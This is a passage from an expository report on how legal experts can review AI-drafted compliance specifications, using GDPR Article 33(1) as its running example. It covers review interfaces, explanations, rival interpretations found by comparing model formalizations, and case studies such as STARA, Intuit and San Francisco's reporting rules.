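The way evidence is presented can affect how long it takes to review. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 US law students three legal complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, with questions about each. Some students saw a one-sentence AI summary, some saw AI highlighting on the full text, and others saw both or neither. Students without AI took about 22 minutes on average. Highlighting alone cut this by 30%, to just under 16 minutes, and the answers were equally accurate. The summary alone saved no time. Students with both were slower than students with highlighting alone, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak.

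The highlighting showed how strongly each word had influenced the model's summary. Nielsen and colleagues also describe an earlier test by Norkute and colleagues, in which two legally trained employees checked AI summaries. The same kind of highlighting cut their time from 148 to 83 seconds per document. Highlighting that was added afterwards to mark words shared by the document and the summary saved no time. The test had only two participants, but it suggests that evidence that shaped a text is more useful to a reviewer than evidence matched to it later.

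The experiment with 206 students could not show whether highlighting helps people catch errors, because it used only complaints whose summaries two attorneys had rated ready to publish.

Lawyers also worry about the words a tool does not highlight. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals and showed them a tool that keeps every word of a document but prints the less important ones in grey. Of the 14 who compared it with AI-generated summaries, ten preferred the grey text, often because they could check the context without opening another document. One said of summaries, "I don't know what got left out". But several feared that the tool would fade a small phrase that changes the meaning, such as "at least". One called it "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word. They all reacted to a demonstration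 that used research papers, so the interviews are evidence of what lawyers want, not of how well they would review with the tool.

The grey text follows a design principle called AI resilience. Users should be able to notice when the AI has made a choice that matters, judge whether it is acceptable and recover if it isn't. A chat window makes this hard because, as Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman point out in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, it gives one final answer and hides how much the model's answers vary. A single answer can also anchor readers, pulling their judgment towards it. Their main example is a US judge who asked chatbots whether "landscaping" in an insurance policy covered an in-ground trampoline. In a breach-notification draft, "the 72 hours start when the incident lead is reasonably certain" sounds like a statement of law. The expert will notice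 the choice more easily if the screen labels the line as a reading of the word "aware".

Reviewers may see such a label and still not act on it. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested a display that split AI answers into separate claims, marked the unsupported ones and listed claims in the sources that the answer had left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers each edited one AI-written text with this display and another with ordinary citations. The display lowered their trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they kept about as much of its text. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the edited texts scored 0.75 with the display and 0.73 without it.

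The participants also found the display harder to use, and over half mentioned a lack of time. The researchers had asked them to aim for 20 minutes per text, and the system was slow, so they might have edited more if they had had longer. Still, it seems safer for a review screen to require a decision on each warning than to rely on the expert to act on it.

### Explanations and confidence scores

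A model can easily add a paragraph arguing for its own reading, but this may make a wrong draft more convincing. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults factual questions with AI answers, some right and some wrong:

| What people saw with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
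| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Clickable sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone made people more likely to agree when it was right and less likely when it was wrong, even though people opened the sources only about a quarter of the time. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their protection against wrong answers.

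Explanations improved people's accuracy in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. People answered 72.5% of the questions correctly when a language model explained the AI's answer, compared with 48.5% when they saw only the answer. They also corrected the AI's mistakes more often, though still less than half the time.

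The two results may differ because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check the explanation, while a general-knowledge question does not. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions together with AI, reports a finding consistent with this. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, meaning that people changed their answer when they should. An expert can easily check an explanation of the 72-hour limit if Article 33(1) is on the screen. An explanation of "aware" is harder to check because the Article does not define the word.

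For open terms like this, showing the expert arguments on both sides may help. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), people judged AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. People accepted about 53% of the wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against. With 25 people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The group that saw only the answer had the lowest overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't support removing explanations altogether.

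The evidence for confidence scores is weaker. In the LSAT experiment, people who saw the AI's predicted probabilities got 47.0% right, slightly less than those who saw only its answer. They did recover from its mistakes somewhat more often. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the AI's displayed confidence did little to predict whether people switched. Palod and colleagues cite earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's accuracy but did not improve their decisions.

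A confidence score is especially unhelpful for a legal draft because it does not show which word is in doubt. A score of 92% beside the notification rule could reflect high confidence in the 72-hour limit but low confidence about when it starts. A note that no source sets a maximum length for the investigation gives the expert something to check.

### Recording a view before seeing the draft

Some designs ask experts to write down their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer can't anchor them. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared this approach with using the AI from the start, in a trial where 70 US doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised GPT-4. Doctors who used the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw the AI's opinion and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% was not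 statistically significant, but the doctors who used the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

These results count against the idea that experts should always answer first, but they come from a setting where the AI was usually right. The AI alone scored at least as well as the doctors did with its help, so moving towards its answer tended to improve their scores. The overall averages do not show which order is safer when the AI is wrong.

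An AI's advice can still sway experts who have already written down their own view. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made their own assessment first, then saw the AI's advice and moved about halfway towards it on average. They moved further under time pressure.

The better reason for an expert to answer before reading the draft is to catch omissions, which the expert can find only by starting from the law. Listing the requirements of Article 33(1) before opening the draft makes the expert start there. None of these experiments tested this approach on legal drafts, but the list takes only a few minutes to write, and the expert does not need to draft the whole specification.

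The system should not show the model the list until the draft is finished. In the doctors' trial, Everett and colleagues saw signs that the AI leaned towards a doctor's answers once it had seen them, despite instructions to analyse the case independently first. An expert could mistake that agreement for confirmation.

### A review screen for Article 33(1)

A screen based on this evidence would first show the official text of Article 33(1) and the date of the version, without the draft. The expert would list what the paragraph requires and write a sentence on when a controller becomes "aware". After the expert saved these notes, the screen would show the draft, which the model would have written without access to the notes.

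The whole paragraph stays on the left in ordinary black type, with nothing faded. The lines of the draft are on the right, each with its evidence and a label:

| Draft line | Evidence beside it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Notify at most 72 hours after the clock starts | "not later than 72 hours", Article 33(1) | Quoted from the law |
| Start the clock at reasonable certainty | "aware", Article 33(1); the EDPB's passage on reasonable certainty | Interpretation |
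| Start the clock after 24 hours of investigation in any case | The EDPB's bank example, which sets no limit | No rule found; company must choose |
| Count weekends | No mention in Article 33(1); the 1971 regulation on time limits | Open question |

Clicking a quotation opens the source at that passage, with the surrounding text. The expert can accept a quoted line after comparing it with the law. The expert must give a decision and a short reason for each of the other lines, and cannot accept them all at once.

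Beside each interpretation, the screen shows one reason for it and one against, but no confidence percentages. For the "reasonable certainty" interpretation, the reason for it is that the EDPB has adopted it, and the reason against it is that EDPB guidelines do not bind the courts. If the sources support a rival interpretation, the expert can open that too.

Each line that lacks a clear source comes with a search record. For the 24-hour cap, the record might show that the system searched the EDPB's guidelines on a given date, which search terms it used, and that it found no maximum. It might also show that the system did not search the national authority's guidance. The expert can then check that guidance before accepting that the company is free to choose.

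The screen also colours any words in Article 33(1) that no line of the draft uses. If the model has dropped the duty to give reasons for a late notification, the last sentence of that paragraph appears in colour with nothing beside it. The colouring works only for text the system has retrieved. If the system never fetched Article 33(5), the duty to keep records will be missing from both sides of the screen, so the expert also has to check the list of documents the model received.

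## Showing the expert rival readings and the cases that separate them

A review screen can label a line as an interpretation only if the drafting system has detected that the text allows more than one reading. Suppose the model writes "start the clock when the monitoring system raises an alert" and cites the word "aware" in Article 33(1) as its source. The quotation is genuine and the sentence is clear, but nothing on the screen indicates that another competent lawyer would start the clock a day or two later.

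In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) call this problem ambiguity collapse. A model settles on one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, without the argument and reflection that people would normally go through first. They accept that a model often has to pick a meaning to be useful. The harm comes when the user never learns that there were other meanings, and when the choice becomes hard to change because people build on it. By the time a regulator questions when the 72 hours began, a company may have written its answer into alerting software, staff training and supplier contracts.

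One of their examples is the US tax agency's online assistant, which does not involve a language model. It asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions, such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer can follow its answer and find out later that courts disagree on the point. Lawyers settle ambiguities too, but a legal opinion usually has an author who gives reasons that other lawyers can challenge.

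### Why one answer from one model is not enough

The obvious remedy is to ask the model which words are ambiguous. In *Beyond Words*, Scher (2026) tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on legal texts from eight cases in the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court. In half of the cases, the model and the court disagreed about whether the text was ambiguous. This is weak evidence about current systems because the sample is small and the model is old. Judges also differ over how clear a text must be before they call it unambiguous, so the court's view is an imperfect standard for grading the model.

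*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that a model's reading can change with the form of the question. The study put 138 invented insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device counts as a car "accessory", to 15 models, phrasing each dispute in nine ways. The phrasings swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", asked whether the customer was *not* covered, or asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The facts and the policy wording stayed the same. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, at least one phrasing produced the opposite answer to the others.

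GPT-4 did better than that total suggests. It gave the same answer to all nine phrasings in only five disputes, but in another 63 only one phrasing produced a different answer. Much of the instability came from awkward questions that people also find hard, such as whether the model disagreed that someone was not covered. The other 14 models were open, many of them small, and all 15 had to answer immediately, without reasoning. Current models probably handle negation much better. Still, a single draft doesn't show what a slightly different request would have produced. This makes possible what Purushothama and colleagues call "prompt shopping", where someone rewords the question until the model gives the answer they want.

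Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026) conclude in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models are not yet fit to help judges resolve questions of interpretation. A compliance team can give models the less demanding task of producing several readings and leave the choice to the expert.

### How far human experts agree

Experts don't always agree on the right reading, which makes these readings harder to judge. *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs* (Horner, Mateis and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which three experienced coders translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal logic of duties, permissions and exceptions. The coders first worked alone. They then agreed on a common list of terms, the named conditions from which rules are built, and wrote the rules independently again.

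| What the coders had to agree on | Identical | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, working alone | 0–10% | about 50% |
| Rules, working alone | 0% | 3% |
| Terms, after agreeing on a list | 30–56% | 85% |
| Rules, after agreeing on a list | 10–30% | 26–53% |

These figures probably overstate how much the coders disagreed about the law, because the experiment compared their rules rather than the decisions those rules would produce. Two people can divide a provision into different rules that decide every case the same way. Still, the experiment shows that a draft can differ from an expert's version without being wrong.

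The expert's version can also be incomplete. Horner and colleagues scored model drafts of an Australian telecommunications code against a human-written set of rules. One clause requires a supplier to explain how it prioritises complaints if a customer is unhappy with the timeframe or asks for urgent treatment. The human version left out the request for urgent treatment. Some models included it, and the scoring method counted their extra rules as errors.

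Horner and colleagues hold that only a court can say authoritatively what a provision means, and only for the provisions it applies in a dispute. So most of a regulation has no authoritative reading to check a draft against. Graus found that drafts matched the Dutch government's decision models on about half of inputs, but this measures agreement with one team's reading, which another competent team might not have matched completely either.

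In practice, these differences end up in working systems. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) describes public authorities, service providers and technology vendors translating the same law separately, with inconsistent results. Asking several experts to encode each provision would expose the differences, but it is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder manages four or five pages a day. Models can produce several versions of a provision quickly, but comparing them remains a problem.

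### Comparing readings by the cases they decide

Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, compare formalizations by their results, so they don't need an official version. They had nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each formalize ten EU provisions. Four of the provisions came from the GDPR, though Article 33 was not among them. The method has five steps:

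1. Each model writes the provision as a tree. The legal consequence, such as "the practice is prohibited", is at the top, and the conditions branch out below it, joined by AND, OR or their negations.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 matches conditions that mean the same thing, because one tree may call something a "legal basis" and another a "lawful ground".
3. For each pair of trees, software finds the most detailed level at which the two still have conditions in common. These shared conditions become the inputs.
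4. A logic solver looks for inputs on which the two trees give different results. If f_A and f_B are the two formalizations, these are the inputs for which f_A XOR f_B is true. XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The software then drops every fact that the disagreement doesn't depend on.
5. Claude Opus 4.6 turns selected disagreements into short stories with a question at the end.

Vernie and Grabmair illustrate this with a made-up law. An organisation may keep personal data if it has a legal basis and no ground for deletion applies. It has to delete the data if (a) the retention period has expired; (b) the person has requested erasure. The drafters put neither "and" nor "or" between (a) and (b), so one formalization treats either condition as enough and the other requires both:

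```
f_either = basis AND NOT (expired OR requested)
f_both   = basis AND NOT (expired AND requested)

f_either XOR f_both = basis AND (expired XOR requested)
```

The last line means that the readings differ only when the organisation has a legal basis and exactly one of the two conditions is met. In one of the resulting stories, a hospital holds a patient's records on a legal basis. The retention period ran out last month, and the patient has not asked for erasure. May the hospital keep the records? A lawyer can answer this without knowing how to read a logical formula. The answer is no if either condition is enough to require erasure, and yes if the law requires both.

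The nine models' trees made 360 pairs, of which 304 had enough in common for a useful comparison. Roughly half of these gave the same result on every input. The others had between one and 58,283 minimal disagreements per pair. Even among the pairs that shared the most conditions, 58% disagreed on at least one case, so similar structure did not guarantee similar results. This fits what Graus found with the wind turbine draft, which resembled the official model but usually gave a different answer.

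Vernie and Grabmair grouped disagreements that had the same cause and kept the simplest one from each group. That left 148 scenarios for the ten provisions.

### A real ambiguity and a plain mistake

One of the scenarios concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans AI systems that sort individuals by biometric data, such as facial features, to infer their race, political opinions or other sensitive traits. It exempts labelling or filtering "lawfully acquired biometric datasets" or "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". The grammar leaves open whether the police also need lawfully acquired data.

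In the scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers race from facial geometry and does not label or filter lawfully acquired datasets. The formalizations by Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.7 and Mistral Large 3 prohibited the system, while those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 allowed it. The ninth, by DeepSeek-V3.2, was structured differently at this point and counted for neither side.

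The split among the eight models corresponds to a dispute among people. Vernie and Grabmair take no position, but they cite both European Commission guidelines, which treat law enforcement as one example of a single exception, and civil-society groups, which argue for a narrower reading. Anyone who had asked only one model would have received a definite answer, and that answer would have depended on the model's supplier.

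Another scenario exposed a mistake. Under an EU directive on consumer contracts, a term can be unfair only if the parties did not negotiate it individually. A term always counts as not negotiated if the seller drafted it in advance and the customer could not influence it. A seller who claims that a standard term was negotiated has to prove it. In the scenario, a gym manager makes up a clause during a sign-up meeting, limiting the gym's liability for injuries to €500. The customer has no chance to change the clause, and the gym can't prove that it was negotiated.

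Under Kimi K2.5's formalization, a clause could be unfair only if there was both advance drafting and a failure of proof. The manager had improvised the wording, so the clause came out as fair. Under the versions by Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.1, either condition was enough, and the clause came out as unfair. Vernie and Grabmair say Kimi's version is wrong because the burden of proof is a procedural safeguard and doesn't add a condition.

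The two scenarios look alike on screen, and the solver can't distinguish a contested exception from a badly encoded one. But the expert has to choose a reading and record the reasons in the Article 5 case, and correct the draft in the gym case.

### What the comparison can miss

The matching step is the weakest part of the method. To choose a model for it, Vernie and Grabmair ran three candidates five times each on three provisions. Only Claude Opus 4.6 matched the conditions consistently on all three provisions. But a model can make the same wrong match every time. There is also no answer key for matching, since two lawyers might pair the conditions differently. Vernie and Grabmair inspected the results and found most matches accurate, but they would have paired some conditions that the model left separate.

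A missed match can hide a disagreement. Vernie and Grabmair excluded pairs of trees with too little in common. Of those pairs, 89% appeared to agree on everything, mainly because the solver had almost nothing to compare. A commercial tool that reports "no disagreements found" should also report how much of each draft it compared.

The models in the study received only the text of each provision, without recitals, official guidelines or definitions from elsewhere in the law. Those sources might have resolved some of the models' disagreements. Nobody checked whether the written scenarios matched the solver's output exactly, and no outside lawyers took part, so the study doesn't show that such scenarios improve an expert's decisions.

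The method can also miss a disagreement about Article 33(1). Suppose two drafts both contain the condition "notified within 72 hours of becoming aware", but awareness means the alert in one model's explanation and confirmation in the other's. The matching step would treat the two conditions as a single input, so the solver would find no disagreement. The method detects differences in how conditions combine, but not in what a shared condition means. The solver can find this disagreement only if each draft replaces "aware" with an event that has a recorded time.

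### Two readings of "aware"

Under Reading A, the 72 hours for notifying the authority start at the first alert. Under Reading B, which the EDPB follows, they start when the company is reasonably certain that a breach has occurred. Suppose the alert comes on Monday at 09:00, the security team confirms the breach on Wednesday at 09:00, and the company notifies the authority on Friday at 09:00. The notification is a day late under Reading A but on time under Reading B.

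| Reading | Clock starts | Time until notice | Within 72 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first alert | Monday 09:00 | 96 hours | No, late |
| B: reasonable certainty | Wednesday 09:00 | 48 hours | Yes, in time |

Written as conditions, the two readings are:

```
f_A:  notice - alert        <= 72 hours
f_B:  notice - confirmation <= 72 hours
```

The confirmation can't come before the alert, so any notice on time under A is also on time under B. The readings differ only on notices sent after A's deadline, 09:00 on Thursday, and no later than B's, 09:00 on Saturday. This window lasts 48 hours, as long as the investigation. The choice between A and B therefore matters more the longer a company investigates, and makes no difference if the alert itself gives certainty. Vernie and Grabmair used only conditions that are true or false, but a solver that handles arithmetic can find such a window.

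The fictional company's cap on investigations adds a third possibility. If the clock starts after 24 hours of investigation in any case, and the investigation began with the alert, the clock starts on Tuesday at 09:00. Friday's notice is then just in time, at exactly 72 hours. The cap and reading B give the same result here, but they would give different results if the notice arrived at 09:01. A company that missed its own stricter deadline by a minute would not necessarily have broken the law, so the expert needs to know which deadline the question is about.

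The expert would see only the three times and the question "Did the company meet the 72-hour limit in Article 33(1)?" The question leaves out the duty to notify "without undue delay", which the company might have broken even if it notified at 48 hours. The possible answers should include "the facts don't settle it". An expert may want to know why the investigation took two days, since the EDPB allows only a short investigation.

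### Turning the answer into a test

Suppose the expert accepts the two-day investigation and answers yes, relying on the EDPB's guidelines. The system can save the decision like this:

```
Facts:      alert Mon 09:00; confirmed Wed 09:00; notice Fri 09:00
Question:   Was the 72-hour limit met?
Answer:     Yes (48 hours)
Rules out:  starting the clock at the first alert
Reason:     EDPB guidelines on reasonable certainty
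Decided by: name of expert, date
```

Every later version of the rule has to give the same answer for these facts, whether a person or a model wrote it. If an engineer connects the countdown to the alert feed because that is where the timestamps are, the test fails before release. The technique is also useful without AI. *Explainability by design* (2025), a study of people encoding legal rules by hand, uses scenarios to check whether the encoded rules are correct.

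The "rules out" line matters when the law changes. If the EU extends the limit to 96 hours, Friday's notice will be in time under both readings. The test will still pass, but it will no longer detect a clock that starts at the alert. Someone will have to move the notice to Saturday at 09:00, 120 hours after the alert and 72 hours after the confirmation. Without a line recording what the test was for, nobody would have a reason to make that change.

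A single scenario also proves little about the rest of a draft. GLM-5.1's formalization gave the right answer in the gym case but contained another mistake. It made advance drafting part of the definition of a term that was not negotiated, while the directive gives it only as one example of such a term. An expert who approved the outcome would also have approved that mistake. Several scenarios around the same boundary, including ones on which the drafts agree, protect better against such mistakes.

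### Constraining the models with legal doctrine

An expert shouldn't have to spend time on disagreements that exist only because a model lacked the relevant sources. One possible way to prevent them is to make the model reason as a court would. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, a paper from the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods, tested this on 13 cases about freedom of assembly from the European Court of Human Rights. Seven models read a summary of the facts, predicted whether the court would find a violation and gave reasons. They did so with six levels of help:

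| What the models received besides the facts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.9% |
| The court's four-step test | 74.9% |
| Passages retrieved from the court's own guide | 80.2% |
| Material from a map of legal concepts, questions and precedents | 87.2% |
| Passages and map material, side by side | 90.1% |
| Passages and map material, combined into an outline | 95.6% |

The four steps of the test are to decide whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified and what follows. Telling the models to use this test raised accuracy by two points, which is not statistically significant. The outline listed the questions to answer, the precedents to consider and the evidence for each, but left every legal conclusion to the model. It raised accuracy by 22.7 points. AI judges also scored the quality of the reasoning from 0 to 1.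 The average was about 0.64 both with no help and with the four-step test, and 0.78 with the outline.

More material did not always improve accuracy. GPT-5, set to reason at length, predicted 85% of outcomes correctly without added material, 54% with the retrieved passages and 100% with the outline.

The evidence is limited to 13 cases about one right, and five of the seven models may have seen the decisions in training. The other two, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, finished training before the court decided the cases. With the outline, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 77% to 100% and DeepSeek-R1's from 64% to 85%, so memorized decisions don't explain the whole improvement. But the court's guide dates from 2025 and may discuss some of the 13 cases, so part of the improvement may have come from looking up the answer.

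For a compliance specification, the result suggests giving every model the same definitions, recitals, guidance and list of questions to work through before comparing their drafts. The remaining disagreements are more likely to be about the law. But shared sources can also remove a reading the expert should see. If all the models receive the EDPB's guidelines, they will probably all start the clock at reasonable certainty, and the expert won't see reading A, even though the guidelines don't bind the courts. A system could run the models twice, first with the Article alone to collect rival readings, then with the full sources to see which readings remain.

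### Objections to showing alternatives

Nine models can all agree on a wrong reading. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so nine matching answers are weaker evidence than nine independent legal opinions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that full agreement may be more worrying than disagreement because it makes a contested term look settled. Comparing drafts can't reveal an error they all share, such as the mistake about advance drafting that both GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.5 made, if those were the only two models compared.

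Agreement among models is therefore a poor reason to shorten the review. If the expert has written down how they read "aware" before seeing any draft, the system can formalize that reading and compare it with the drafts. When all the drafts agree, the system can also ask a model for the strongest contrary reading.

Some researchers would rather reduce the disagreement. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had a panel of models judge 5,000 chatbot scenarios against written principles for AI behaviour. The verdicts became more consistent when the researchers revised ambiguous principles or told the models which method of interpretation to use. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise when it may reflect several defensible views.

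When models read a specification differently, what to do depends on whose words are unclear. The expert needs to know about disagreement over Article 33(1), because the company can't rewrite it. But if one model counts the company's own 24-hour cap from the alert and another counts it from the moment an analyst opens the case, the cap is badly worded and the company should rewrite it.

The number of alternatives is a practical problem. The 148 scenarios average about 15 per provision. At five minutes each, one provision would take 75 minutes, and a tired expert may start clicking through without reading carefully. In the test with NASA researchers, people who saw warnings about an AI text but were short of time kept almost as much of it as people who saw no warnings.

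Vernie and Grabmair capped the list at 25 scenarios per provision, dropping those with the most facts first. This keeps the list readable but doesn't account for how often a situation arises or how many people it affects. A company could use its incident log to rank the scenarios. The scenario about the alert and the confirmation would rank near the top, since which of the two starts the clock can matter in any breach that takes time to investigate.

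Whoever chooses the alternatives can steer the expert's decision, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Two readings side by side look like a complete list, although the 24-hour cap shows that there can be a third. Someone who wanted the 72-hour clock to start late could make that reading seem moderate by presenting it next to an absurd one, such as starting the clock when the breach occurred. Telling the expert that seven of nine models chose one reading would encourage them to go with the majority.

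Some of this is avoidable. The screen can show the scenario first and reveal the readings, without model names or vote counts, only after the expert has answered. It can offer "neither" as an answer. The system can also keep every reading it generated, including those it didn't show, so that a second reviewer can check whether the expert had a fair choice.

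## How the expert's job changes from writing to reviewing

An expert who writes a specification by hand spends most of the time finding the law, reading it and writing down what it requires. For example, *AI for Statutory Simplification* (Hariri and Ho, 2025) reports that about six lawyers spend roughly six months updating the US Department of Labor's survey of state unemployment insurance laws, which consists of 200 pages of tables. They define the legal questions, look for differences between state and federal law, and check new statutes, regulations and court decisions.

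When a model does the searching and drafting, the expert still makes the decisions but no longer comes across each requirement while writing, so looking for omissions becomes a separate task.

### The tasks before and after

| Step | When the expert writes | When the model drafts | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | Expert settles the scope while reading | Expert states in advance which law, date and situations the draft must cover | Expert |
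| Fix inputs and outcomes | Expert and engineer work them out as they go | Expert lists them first; engineer confirms that the company's systems record them | Expert, with engineer |
| Find the sources | Expert searches and reads | Model searches; expert checks where it looked and reads what it cites | Expert |
| Write rules and code | Expert writes the rules, engineer writes the code | Model drafts both | No decision until review |
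| Choose between readings | Expert picks one, often without noting the others | Expert compares several and records a reason | Expert |
| Look for omissions | Happens partly through writing | Expert starts from the law and checks the draft against it | Expert |
| Reject a line | Expert rewrites it | Expert explains the fault so that the model or a colleague can fix it | Expert |
| Test and connect the code | Engineer | Engineer, using test answers from the expert | Engineer |

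The expert's time on inputs and outcomes is well spent, since a correct list of them improved Graus's drafts more than anything else.

The expert needs the organisation's authority to say what the law requires, and the engineer needs to know the company's systems. Some problems need both. Suppose a 72-hour deadline starts when a company becomes aware of a breach, at 09:00 on the Friday before the clocks go back in October. A program that adds three calendar days sets the deadline at 09:00 on Monday, 73 hours later. The expert decides whether "72 hours" means elapsed hours, and the engineer stores the times so that the program counts those hours correctly. An engineer who spots the problem should take the legal question to the expert rather than settle it in the code.

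The expert needs to explain each rejection carefully. If the expert only writes "wrong" beside a line, the model may make the wrong change, such as deleting a correct exception. A more useful note is "The deadline in Article 33(1) runs from awareness of the breach, not from the breach itself. Change the starting point and leave the exception alone." The engineer can also turn that note into a test.

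Current models still need this kind of supervision on long assignments. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the leading model fully passed only about a quarter of the tasks on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which tests multi-step legal work. A model can do much of a task well without fully passing it. All three authors work for micro1, which publishes other legal benchmarks. Vals AI (2025), which evaluates AI models, compared lawyers with AI products on legal research and found that the lawyers did better on four of the ten question types. Their advantage seemed to come from understanding context, comparing jurisdictions and using judgment.

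### When the model and the experts disagree

The Department of Labor survey also shows what reviewing a model's findings involves. Researchers at Stanford's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab) built a search tool called STARA (Statutory Research Assistant). It splits a legal code into provisions, adds the definitions and cross-references each one depends on, and has a language model judge which provisions match a description. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions from the survey.

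In 181 cases, STARA reported a provision that the Department's lawyers had not listed. The researchers, some of whom had helped build STARA, then read the statutes and found that it was right in 135 of these cases. It had misread the law in 44 and cited the wrong state in two. A reviewer who trusted the official tables would therefore have rejected 135 correct findings. The Department did not review the results.

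Many of the 44 misreadings came from how the researchers framed the questions. Michigan's code, for example, still contains a method of calculating benefits that applies only to benefit years beginning before October 2000. STARA counted it because nobody had said whether to include expired rules. A request to draft rules from Article 33(1) also needs an instruction about dates, especially if an amendment changes the deadline only for later breaches.

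STARA also missed 69 provisions that the lawyers had listed. Keyword filters, which the researchers used to save computing time, had removed some provisions with unusual wording. In other cases the rule was in a regulation, and STARA had searched only statutes. The researchers could count these misses because they had the lawyers' list. A company writing a new specification has no such list, so its expert has to use some of the time saved on drafting to do a separate search for missed provisions.

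### Intuit and the 900-page tax bill

Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, used models on the One Big Beautiful Bill, a US tax law of more than 900 pages. According to VentureBeat, the team began while the bill was still in Congress, before the tax authority had published any forms or instructions.

ChatGPT and other general-purpose models summarised the House version and then the Senate version. The two versions worded the same provisions differently, but both referred to the same sections of the existing tax code, so the models could use those sections to match the provisions. The team then narrowed the list to provisions that affect TurboTax customers.

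TurboTax runs on a programming language that Intuit developed for its own use. The team used Claude to translate provisions into that language and to identify which existing code each change affected. Intuit also built a tool that generated most of the product's new screens from the changes in the law, and developers adjusted the rest by hand. It built a new testing system as well. The old tests reported only a pass or a failure, so a developer had to search the tax return's data file for the cause. The new system points to the code responsible, explains the failure and lets the developer correct it there.

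Intuit has other models evaluate the generated output, but a tax expert still judges whether it is correct. This matches the division in the table, where the new tests help an engineer find a fault quickly but someone who knows tax law has to decide what the right answer is.

Intuit says that comparing the two versions and selecting the provisions took hours instead of weeks, and that the previous big tax law, in 2017, took its team months without AI. These accounts come from two Intuit executives. VentureBeat's article gives no error rate, no count of drafts that the tax experts rejected and no timed comparison. The 2017 law was also a different and less complex text, so the difference in time can't all be due to AI. The number of provisions that Intuit had to rewrite once the official forms came out would be more informative.

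### San Francisco's reporting rules

San Francisco's laws and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors, the elected city council, total nearly 16 million words. Many provisions require departments to write regular reports, and some of these requirements are obsolete. One requires a report every two years on newspaper racks that the city has since removed. The City Attorney's Office worked with RegLab to find all the reporting requirements.

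The team first defined what counts as a required report, and STARA then searched the laws and resolutions for matches. Lawyers checked every result by hand, according to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants. The office then asked each department which reports it still needed. The San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025) gives the outcome:

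| Reporting requirements | Number |
|---|---|
| Found by STARA | 528 |
| Open to change by ordinance | 488 |
| Proposed for deletion | 140 |
| Proposed for modification | 34 |
| Left alone | 314 |

None of these numbers measures how often STARA was right. The 174 proposed changes reflect the city's view of which reports it still needs, and a report can be useless even if STARA identified it correctly. The announcement doesn't give the number of STARA's findings that the lawyers rejected.

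AI saved time only on the search, which took minutes. Apolitical reports that checking the results, consulting departments and writing the proposal took about as long as they would have without AI. Even so, City Attorney David Chiu says in *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), RegLab's own account, that the office would probably never have started the project without the tool. In a related search, STARA found all 111 of the city's known commissions and another 33.

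The ordinance then had to pass the Board of Supervisors, whose members had not taken part in the lawyers' review. By June 2026 it was 362 pages long. The board's clerk complained that the official summary left out some of the changes, and that she and a colleague had trouble working out what other changes did. Mission Local (2026), a local news site, reported that one supervisor, Myrna Melgar, ran the text through Claude to understand it. The board postponed the vote.

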